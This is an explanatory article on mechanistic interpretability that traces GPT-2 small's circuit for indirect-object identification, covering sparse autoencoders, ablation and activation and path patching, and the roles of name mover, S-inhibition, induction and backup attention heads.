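# Tracing the circuit for indirect-object identification in language models, from names to prediction

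## The task and the parts of a language model involved

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence with the name of a recipient. The sentence introduces two people, repeats the name of one of them as the giver of something, and stops just before the recipient's name. An English reader completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. IOI has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained neural network by testing what each part of the network contributes.

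Circuit tracing began with work on an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claimed that the classifier's neurons and the weights between them form small, readable algorithms, which it called circuits. In one example, the network builds a curve detector from cruder detectors of lines and curves in earlier layers. Language models needed a different treatment because much of their computation moves information from one word to another, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) worked out the algebra for that. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then traced the indirect-object identification (IOI) task through GPT-2 small. A year later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity*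 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) showed how to break a language model's activity into finer pieces than its neurons.

### The sentence and its twin

The example has fourteen tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a language model operates on. S1 and S2 are the positions of the first and second occurrences of the repeated name, which is the subject (S) of the last clause. IO is the position of the other name, the indirect object. END is the position of the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. Swapping the first two names gives another example with the same answer.

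| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5–9 | 10 | 11–13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John-first | When | John (S1) | and | Mary (IO) | went to the store , | John (S2) | gave a drink | to (END) |
| Mary-first | When | Mary (IO) | and | John (S1) | went to the store , | John (S2) | gave a drink | to (END) |

Papers on the task call the John-first order BABA and the Mary-first order ABBA, where A is the name to predict and B is the repeated name. The Mary-first prompt is included to rule out simpler explanations for a correct answer. A model that always output the second name in the sentence would correctly answer "Mary" on the John-first prompt but wrongly answer "John" on the Mary-first prompt.

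Wang and colleagues give a three-step rule that solves both:

1. Find the names in the sentence so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The rule doesn't use grammar and gives no answer when both names occur twice, but it is enough for ordinary IOI sentences. GPT-2 small's outputs usually match it. Across 100,000 generated examples, the model scored the IO name above the S name 99.3% of the time. Many different computations would produce the same outputs, so this match doesn't show how the model produces them.

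### From fourteen tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 small begins by turning each token into a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of a vector for the token's identity and a vector for its position. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every later part of the model adds its output. The model has twelve layers, and each layer makes two additions to the stream x:

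x ← x + (the sum of the outputs of 12 attention heads)

x ← x + (the output of an MLP layer)

Layers only add to the stream, so a later component can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at END by a matrix with one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score for each possible next token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" exactly when Mary's logit is higher.

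Because the stream is a sum, the logits are very nearly a sum too, with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the starting vector. The sum is not exact because layer normalisation rescales the vector before the final multiplication. So it makes sense to ask how much a given head added to Mary's score.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It feeds the vector there through a bank of neurons, simple units that each apply a non-linear function to a weighted sum of their inputs, and adds the result back to the stream. Only attention heads carry information between positions, and IOI consists largely of doing so, which makes the heads a good place to start. MLP layers have also been harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their 2021 analysis and admitted having had much less success with them.

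GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each layer. The papers number both layers and heads from zero, so "head 9.6" is the seventh head of the tenth layer. A head has four matrices, written here as Q, K, V and O. To compute its output at a destination position t, it uses the stream at t and at every source position s up to and including t:

query q(t) = Q x(t), key k(s) = K x(s), value v(s) = V x(s)

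attention weight A(t, s) = softmax over s of q(t) · k(s)

output at t = O × (the sum over s of A(t, s) v(s))

The query, key and value vectors have 64 numbers each. The formula omits a constant that scales the product of query and key. The attention weights are positive and add up to one. A source position whose key closely matches the query gets most of the weight, and the head then copies mainly from that position.

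The formula has two parts. The queries and keys, which Elhage and colleagues named the QK circuit, determine how much the head takes from each position. The values and output matrix, which they named the OV circuit, determine what the head takes and in what form it adds this to the residual stream at the destination. They also pointed out that in a model with no MLP layers, holding the attention weights from a given text fixed makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of work up to this year, still explain transformers through the residual stream and these two parts of a head.

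### How one head feeds another

If a head produces the answer by copying the IO name to END, it must attend to position 4 on the John-first prompt and position 2 on the Mary-first prompt. Its inputs must therefore differ between the two prompts in a way that directs its attention to the IO name in each.

The keys at positions 2 and 4 cannot supply the difference by themselves. Attention in GPT-2 runs only backwards, so the stream at each position doesn't depend on later tokens, and neither name has occurred twice by position 4. The information that John is the repeated name first becomes available at S2. It has to move from there to END and enter the head's query. Wang and colleagues used a milder form of this argument to decide where to search. They reasoned that the IO name's key probably holds little task-specific information because the name comes early in the sentence.

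The head therefore depends on earlier heads, a dependence that Elhage and colleagues call composition. It can happen in three ways, one for each matrix a head uses to read the stream.

- Through the queries. An earlier head adds something to the stream at the destination, and this changes which keys the later head's query matches. In the example, information about the repeated name arrives at END and shifts a later head's attention from John to Mary.
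- Through the keys. An earlier head adds something at a source position, and this changes how well that position matches. For instance, one head can write at position 3 of the John-first prompt that the word before "and" was "John". A later head at S2, with a query for "John", can then find position 3.
- Through the values. An earlier head again adds something at a source position, but the later head's weights stay as they were, and what changes is the content it copies. If a head has noted at S2 that this name stood earlier in the sentence, a later head at END that attends to S2 can carry the note along.

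Wang and colleagues report all three kinds of composition in the IOI circuit. Composition through values is the simplest, because moving information from one position to a second and then to a third amounts to moving it from the first to the third. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the two heads as one "virtual attention head". Composition through queries or keys does not reduce to a single head in this way, and it lets later heads have attention patterns that no first-layer head could produce. Elhage and colleagues found early evidence of how much this matters in their small models. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text (predicting "Potter" after a second "Harry"), developed only in models with at least two attention layers.

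### Circuits, and why a head is an awkward unit

The whole model can be drawn as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their IOI circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each of these heads matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all possible pairs of a head and a position.

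The difficult part of that definition is showing that the components are responsible for the behaviour. A diagram of attention heads and their connections is only a hypothesis until someone disables the rest of the model (ablation) and finds that the behaviour survives. Even that result can mislead when the model has backup components that take over.

A second difficulty concerns the circuit's nodes. Olah and colleagues had defined a circuit as a graph of features, meaning directions in a layer's activity that each stand for one understandable thing. Wang and colleagues used whole heads as nodes, and said that this made their definition coarser. Using whole heads works well if each head does one job, but most seem to do several.

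In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the ten features to which each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contributed most, and judged by hand what those features had in common. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. The estimate is rough because it rests on ten features per head and human judgment, but it would have to be far off for most heads to have a single role. For example, successor heads are named for turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also help to form acronyms and compare numbers, as He, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of earlier findings in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*.

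One job can also be spread over several heads. He and colleagues trained substitutes for the attention layers of two other models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The substitutes consist of thousands of narrow heads that each write along a single direction, and about a quarter of these narrow heads were spread across more than one of the original heads.

Both facts complicate the usual experiments. If a head has five jobs, disabling it damages all five, so the result shows that the head matters but not what for. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, makes this point and calls separating the functions inside one head an open research challenge. That seems a little too pessimistic after the work of He and colleagues, though their results on Pythia and Llama are not findings about GPT-2 small.

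For IOI, the harm is probably modest, because the sentences are all of one kind and a head's other functions may hardly come into play on them. But a head's label describes its role on IOI sentences and may be a poor description of the head in general. For example, the circuit Wang and colleagues found contains induction heads whose output signals a position, which is different from the function for which such heads were first known.

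### Features and superposition

Like heads, neurons can have several unrelated roles. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in their image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This makes circuits harder to trace. If two connected neurons each respond to five different things, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which can't be considered one at a time.

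A feature is meant to be the cleaner unit. In language models, it is a direction in the activations that stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this word is a name that occurred earlier". The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This is only a working definition; in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three possible definitions and did not commit to any of them.

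The same paper suggests why features don't match individual neurons. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles. A model could use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, every direction that overlaps with it also registers a little activity. With five directions spaced evenly around a circle, for example, a feature at strength 1 reads as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours.

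Whether superposition is worth the interference it causes depends on how often features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, placed them at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored additional ones at overlapping angles. Rare features seldom interfere, and a non-linear step at the output can filter out small amounts of noise. The experiment shows that superposition can happen in a trained network, though Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far the result applies to large models.

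Units can also be muddled without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes polysemanticity as a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art systems.

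### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie at odd angles in the activation space, one has to find them. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations while the model itself stays unchanged. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how strongly each feature is present in the activation x:

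f(x) = ReLU( W (x − c) + b )

Here W is a matrix with one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then builds an approximation x̂ of the activation out of the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length one:

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ( f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x) )

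The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many or strong features. The constant α sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler version in which the encoder and decoder share one matrix and there is no offset c. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on eight billion activations.

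An invented example with three features in two dimensions shows the purpose of the second term. The feature directions are d₁ = (1, 0) for "this name occurred earlier", d₂ = (0, 1) for "subject of a clause" and d₃ = (−0.8, −0.6) for "legal text". The encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, c is zero, and every entry of b is −0.2. At S2 the model produces the activation x = (3.2, 2.2).

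- Feature 1: 3.2 − 0.2 = 3.0.
- Feature 2: 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0.
- Feature 3: −0.8 × 3.2 − 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.2 = −4.08, which ReLU turns into 0.

The reconstruction is 3.0 d₁ + 2.0 d₂ = (3.0, 2.0), which in words means "a name that occurred earlier, as the subject of a clause". With α = 0.01, the loss is 0.08 for the reconstruction plus 0.05 for the features, or 0.13.

However, three directions in a plane allow other answers. The strengths 7, 5 and 5 give (7 − 4, 5 − 3) = (3, 2), the same reconstruction, but they would imply that John's name appears in a legal text. These strengths add up to 17, against 5 in the first description, so the penalty raises the loss to 0.25. Choosing the first description on this basis assumes that the true description is the sparse one, which is reasonable if superposition works as the toy models suggest. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are really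 composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

The reconstruction in the example also misses the activation by (0.2, 0.2). Kissane and colleagues write this remainder into the equation as an error term ε:

x = x̂ + ε(x)

The equation always holds because ε is defined as whatever the SAE fails to capture, but ε may still matter to the model's computation. The rest of the model uses the full x, so a circuit made only of features leaves out any computation that depends on ε. The same caution applies to transcoders, a variant that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input.

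## Choosing prompts, a contrast and a measure

Tracing a circuit begins with prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. Researchers then need a contrast, meaning a second kind of prompt on which the behaviour changes or disappears, and a numerical measure of how much of the behaviour remains. These choices limit which components an experiment can find.

### The IOI prompts

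Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to" and "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument, and afterwards [B] said to". They drew the names at random from 100 English first names and took places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template has two versions, which differ in the order of the first two names. Every name, place and object is a single token, so S2 is at the same position in all sentences from one template, and the answer has a single logit.

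Across 100,000 of these prompts, the mean logit difference (the IO name's logit minus the S name's) is 3.56. The IO name almost always has the higher logit, but its mean probability is only 49% because other words, such as "the", can also follow "gave a drink to". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) warns that a third token can have a higher logit than both names, and reports that GPT-2 small is about 91% accurate on the paper's own IOI test set. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on another set.

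The mean also obscures the prompts on which the model does poorly. A LessWrong post, *gpt 2 sometimes fails at ioi*, describes running the model on all of the roughly nine million John-first prompts that the original templates and word lists allow. The S name outscored the IO name in 1.348% of them, and the failures cluster on certain names. When Lisa is the subject and Katie the indirect object, the mean logit difference is 0.02, so the model scores the two names almost equally on average.

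### What a logit difference means

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the same total, which cancels in a ratio of two probabilities:

P(Mary) / P(John) = exp( logit(Mary) − logit(John) )

A logit difference of 3.56 therefore makes the right name exp(3.56) ≈ 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The logit difference can also be calculated from the two probabilities. On the single example that Wang and colleagues give, the model assigns 68.3% to "Mary" and 2.3% to "John". The ratio is 29.7, so the logit difference is ln(29.7) ≈ 3.39, which makes this sentence slightly harder than average.

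### Choosing a contrast

An experiment with two prompts can only reveal components whose activity differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide, list several ways to alter an IOI sentence. Applied to the John-first prompt, they look like this:

| Contrast | Prompt | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated names (ABC) | When Alice and Bob … Carol gave a drink to | Every name; no name repeats | The sentence frame and the positions of the names |
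| S2 becomes the IO name | When John and Mary … Mary gave a drink to | Which name repeats, where it first stood, and the answer | The first clause; one name still repeats |
| First two names swapped | When Mary and John … John gave a drink to | Where each name first stands | The repeated name and the answer |
| S2 becomes a new name | When John and Mary … Alice gave a drink to | No name repeats | The first clause, with both candidates |
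| New names, same pattern | When Bob and Alice … Bob gave a drink to | The names and the answer | The pattern of repetition and all positions |

Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts for most of their experiments. These prompts remove the name repetition that every IOI sentence has and that the three-step rule depends on. They keep the grammar, so a component that only detects that a name should come next behaves much the same on both prompts and doesn't show up in the comparison.

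Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow contrasts for exploring, because a small change isolates what each component tracks, and broad ones for checking a finished circuit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, repeats a stronger point from earlier work, that the contrast prompt essentially defines the task. That seems right for IOI. With the new-names contrast, for example, the experiment tests where the model stores the identity of the names, but not how it detects the repetition.

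### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation and measures how the model's output changes. That change depends on the replacement value. For example, suppose a head at S2 writes 10 units along some direction whenever the word there is a name, and 2 more if that name occurred earlier. On the John-first prompt it writes 12.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. It removes the 2 units that signal repetition, but also the 10 that later layers may rely on as a constant.
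- Mean ablation over IOI prompts sets it to 12 and changes nothing, because a name repeats in every IOI prompt.
- Mean ablation over ABC prompts sets it to 10, which removes only the repetition signal.
- Resampling ablation copies the value from one other prompt. From an ABC prompt it is also 10, though a real head's output would carry traces of that prompt's particular names too.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they disabled parts of the model by replacing activations with their mean over ABC prompts. They averaged separately within each template because a position's grammatical role varies between templates. Position 10 holds "John" in the running example, but it holds a comma in "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". Averaging across both templates would mix activations from a name and a comma, and the ablation would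 damage grammatical information unrelated to the task.

Averages also have a drawback, because a mean over prompts is an activation that no input produces, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer values from a real contrast prompt, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation. The choice also affects the score a finished circuit receives.

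### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. A test of one head with the John-first prompt and its ABC counterpart goes as follows.

1. Run the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" and save the head's output.
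3. Run the John-first prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the first. A large drop means that the head's normal output was needed.

Researchers repeat this for all 144 heads and average over many pairs of prompts. This direction, from the contrast into the original, is called noising. It amounts to resampling ablation and tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts the head's John-first output into the ABC run and measures how much of the preference for Mary returns, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

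Noising and denoising the same head can give very different results. If a head at S2 records where John first appeared, noising it makes performance worse, because later heads no longer receive information about which name to avoid. Denoising it in the ABC run barely changes Mary's score, because that prompt contains no Mary to copy. The opposite happens when several heads can each do the same job. Noising one changes little because the others still work, while denoising one is enough to restore the answer.

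Vaidvanathan and colleagues express the gap as an interaction term, which measures how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Denoising head 9.9, which copies the answer to END, raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. The head ranks first by denoising but twelfth by noising.

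How closely noising and denoising agree depends on the contrast. Across all heads of GPT-2 small, their rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the contrast swapped the sentence's two names, but 0.509 with ABC prompts. This fits a proof by Vaidvanathan and colleagues that the interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations. Swapping the names isn't the better contrast for every purpose, though, because noising would then leave all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26, including one that it ranks second with ABC prompts.

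### Path patching

Overwriting a head's output changes the input of everything downstream, so ordinary patching can't show which later component used that output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. For example, it can test whether head A at END changes where a later head B attends by contributing to B's query.

1. Run the John-first and ABC prompts and save the activations from both.
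2. Run the John-first prompt again with A's output taken from the ABC run. Hold every other head's output at its John-first value, but recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation.
3. In this run, calculate the query that B would have formed and save it. It differs from B's normal query only because of what A sent, either straight through the residual stream or by way of MLP layers.
4. Run the John-first prompt a last time, with B's query set to the saved one. Compute everything after B normally.
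5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 isolates the connection from A to B. Otherwise, A could change some head C, which could then change B, and the experimenter would attribute the whole effect to the link from A to B. To measure a head's direct effect on the prediction, the experimenter targets the final residual stream at END instead of B's query. Wang and colleagues started with these direct effects and worked backwards, averaging each test over more than 200 pairs of prompts, until they had found most of the 26 heads in their circuit.

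In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched whole heads one at a time, with S2 changed to the IO name. Every head they detected belonged to the published circuit, but they found at most one of the three main heads that copy the answer. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

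### Why measures disagree

Logit difference is only one way to score these experiments. Another is the probability of the right name. A third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution p with the distribution q after patching:

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

This measure is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. Two hypothetical patches, applied to the example where the model gives Mary a probability of 68.3%, show how the measures can disagree. The first halves the probability of both names. The second multiplies John's probability by ten and leaves Mary's unchanged. In both cases, the probabilities of all other tokens change by the same factor to keep the total at 1.

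| | Mary | John | Other tokens | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.3% | 2.3% | 29.4% | 3.39 | 0 |
| First patch | 34.2% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 3.39 | 0.26 |
| Second patch | 68.3% | 23.0% | 8.7% | 1.09 | 0.31 |

Logit difference doesn't detect the first patch, and Mary's probability doesn't detect the second. KL divergence detects both but doesn't show whether the model has stopped predicting a name or started to confuse the two names. Confusion between the names is the change that matters for IOI, which is a good reason to use logit difference.

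Another problem with probability is that the same change in a logit affects it very differently depending on where it starts. Adding 2 to Mary's logit raises her probability from 30% to 76%, but from 0.2% to only 1.5%. Zhang and Nanda encountered this problem when they denoised from ABC prompts, where the original IO name has a probability of 0.0005. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's logit, but here its probability could hardly fall any further. As a result, probability missed the two main heads of this kind, while logit difference detected both.

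Logit difference can mislead too. If the contrast prompt strongly favours the wrong name, a patch that only damages the model brings the two names' logits closer together, which looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each name's logit separately and using several measures, since each is easy to compute. They trust logit difference most when the measures conflict.

### Signs of a bad contrast

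Some contrasts fail before any patching. If the model's logit difference is nearly the same on both prompts, there is little to restore or destroy. This matters especially for the common normalised score:

(patched − contrast) / (original − contrast)

Here each term is a logit difference. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. When the denominator is close to zero, small fluctuations produce huge scores.

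Noise can also disrupt attention inside the model. Zhang and Nanda compared changing S2 to the IO name with adding random noise to the vector for S2, a method from research on factual recall. On normal IOI prompts, the heads that copy the answer give the IO name an average attention weight of 0.58. Changing the name kept this pattern but swapped the two names' roles. Adding noise split the attention, with 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1. When they then restored the value vectors of the earlier heads that steer these copying heads, the normalised score reached 1.04 after the name change but only 0.49 after the noise.

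The noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. The head's usual attention from S2 to S1 had largely disappeared. This suggests that the noise had disrupted the mechanism Zhang and Nanda were trying to locate, though they regard the evidence as tentative.

A contrast can also miss what an experimenter is looking for even when it leaves the model working normally. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S1 and the IO name instead of S2, almost all their methods found all three main copying heads. They recommend corrupting different tokens in turn wherever the task allows.

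## Finding the attention heads that matter

Wang and colleagues found the heads of the IOI circuit in rounds of path patching, working backward from the prediction at END. Path patching measures how much a connection matters but not what passes along it, so after each round the researchers also examined where the new heads attend and what they write.

### The heads that write the answer

In the first round, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits at END with its contribution on an ABC prompt. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally increase the model's preference for "Mary". Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce that preference.

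Wang and colleagues called heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name movers, hypothesizing that they attend to a name and copy it to the output. The name movers' attention weight from END to the IO name averages 0.59. The more one of these heads attends to a name, the more strongly it writes in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples.

A further test checked the copying without relying on each head's attention. It took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

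A name mover would therefore copy "John" just as well as "Mary". It outputs "Mary" because it attends to "Mary", so whatever directs its attention must solve the task.

### The heads that steer the name movers

The second round targeted the name movers' queries at END. Four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched the connections from all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the IO name. They named these heads "S-inhibition heads" because the heads normally reduce attention to the subject's name.

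S-inhibition heads attend from END mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. On the John-first prompt, they copy information from S2 at position 10 to END at position 14. The name movers' queries then match the key of "Mary" at position 4 better than the key of "John" at position 2.

There are two obvious candidates for what the head copies. One is the identity of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal. This would turn the name movers' attention away from "John" wherever it appears. The other is the position signal, information about where the repeated name first appeared, which could turn their attention away from that position whatever name is there. On an ordinary IOI prompt, both signals direct attention away from the same word, so we can't separate their effects by watching the model solve the task.

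### Separating the token signal from the position signal

To make the signals disagree, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a different prompt into an ordinary IOI prompt, then let the rest of the model compute as usual. The table illustrates their six conditions with the John-first prompt, but the logit differences are averages over their whole set of sentences. A negative difference means that "John" has the higher logit on average.

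| Prompt that supplies the S-inhibition outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary … John gave | First name | John | 3.55 |
| When Bob and Alice … Bob gave | First name | Unrelated name | 2.45 |
| When Mary and John … Mary gave | First name | Mary | 1.77 |
| When Mary and John … John gave | Second name | John | −0.99 |
| When Alice and Bob … Bob gave | Second name | Unrelated name | −1.96 |
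| When John and Mary … Mary gave | Second name | Mary | −3.16 |

The most informative result is in the fourth row, where the S-inhibition outputs come from the Mary-first prompt, which has the same answer. Patching them into the John-first prompt nevertheless makes the model prefer "John", because their position signal steers the name movers away from the second name, which is "Mary" in that prompt.

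Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum describes all six results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

"Position" is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. "Token" is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the IO name. For the fourth row the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, against a measured −0.99. The mean error over the six conditions is 7% of the normal logit difference. Two coefficients fitted to six averages are modest evidence that the signals are additive, but the position signal has the larger effect regardless of the fit, because the sign of the logit difference in the table depends only on the position signal.

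### Where the signals come from

S-inhibition heads attend to S2 and not to S1, so information about S1's position must already be present at S2. Wang and colleagues looked for the source of this information by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, and found four heads with a clear effect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1, so they are duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1 ("and" on the John-first prompt, "went" on the Mary-first prompt), which identifies them as induction heads.

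To continue a repeated sequence, an induction head works together with a previous token head in an earlier layer. On the John-first prompt, the steps would be:

1. At position 3, the previous token head attends to position 2 and records that the word before "and" was "John".
2. At position 10, the word is "John" again. The induction head's query looks for a position whose preceding word was "John", and its key at position 3 matches.
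3. The induction head copies "and" from position 3 to position 10, which raises the logit of "and" as the next word.

To find the previous token heads, Wang and colleagues patched paths into the induction heads' keys at the position after S1. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effect, and both attend mainly to the preceding token. They also looked for heads that act through the induction heads' queries, a mechanism earlier work had described in GPT-2, but found no significant effect.

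The first two steps happen in the IOI circuit as expected. The third step doesn't help, because the answer isn't "and", and the model doesn't predict the answer at position 10. Instead, an S-inhibition head later reads the induction head's output at S2 and uses it as a pointer to S1. This was unexpected because induction heads were known for predicting the next token, not for passing on a location. A plausible explanation for how the output conveys a location is that a vector copied from position 3 differs from one copied from position 5, since each contains traces of its own position. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the mechanism works.

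The position signal passes through the duplicate token and induction heads, but the token signal mostly doesn't. Patching these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the token signal directly from S2, since the word there is the repeated name.

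Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also affect the S-inhibition heads' keys at S2, and so help determine where those heads attend. Wang and colleagues call 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate token head and the other two "fuzzy" induction heads, because they spread their attention over more tokens. For example, 5.8 gives the token after S1 a weight below 0.1, though only the first token of the text gets a larger weight.

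The labels for these early heads also apply, at least partly, outside IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test. On ordinary text it attends strongly to the current token, and it attends to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name.

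### What happens without the name movers

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary", measured by the logit difference, fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. They repeated the path patching from the first round with the name movers disabled and found that heads that had contributed little on a normal run now supplied most of the answer.

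They selected eight of these heads, called them backup name movers, and added them to the circuit. The selection was somewhat arbitrary: it took in every head that belonged to no other class and whose direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%. The eight do not behave alike:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble the name movers, with similar attention patterns and outputs.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to S1 and the IO name and copy both.
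- Head 11.2 attends more to S1 and mainly copies the S name.
- Head 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers the logit of the name there.

The backup heads probably explain much of the gap that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured between the effects of restoring head 9.9 and removing it. A circuit without the backups can perform the task well and still be incomplete, because the whole model relies on those backups when other heads are removed.

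It is unclear why a model would have spare heads. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a possible cause but didn't test this. Dropout is a training technique that disables random parts of a network at each step, which favors networks that can work without any one part. Heads that start to copy "Mary" account for only part of the recovery, and some of it comes from heads that normally lower the model's score for "Mary".

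### The heads that push against the answer

Wang and colleagues called heads 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend from END to the names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Reversing the sign of their output and repeating the copying test gives a score of 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that lowering the right answer's logit helps the model to hedge, since the training loss is very high for confident mistakes.

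McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave a better account by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They found that the head does one main job, which has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

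On IOI sentences, the same rule works against the correct answer. By the time head 10.7 runs, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already written "Mary" into the residual stream at END. Because "Mary" is a predicted token that occurs earlier in the text, head 10.7 suppresses it, though not strongly enough to change the model's answer.

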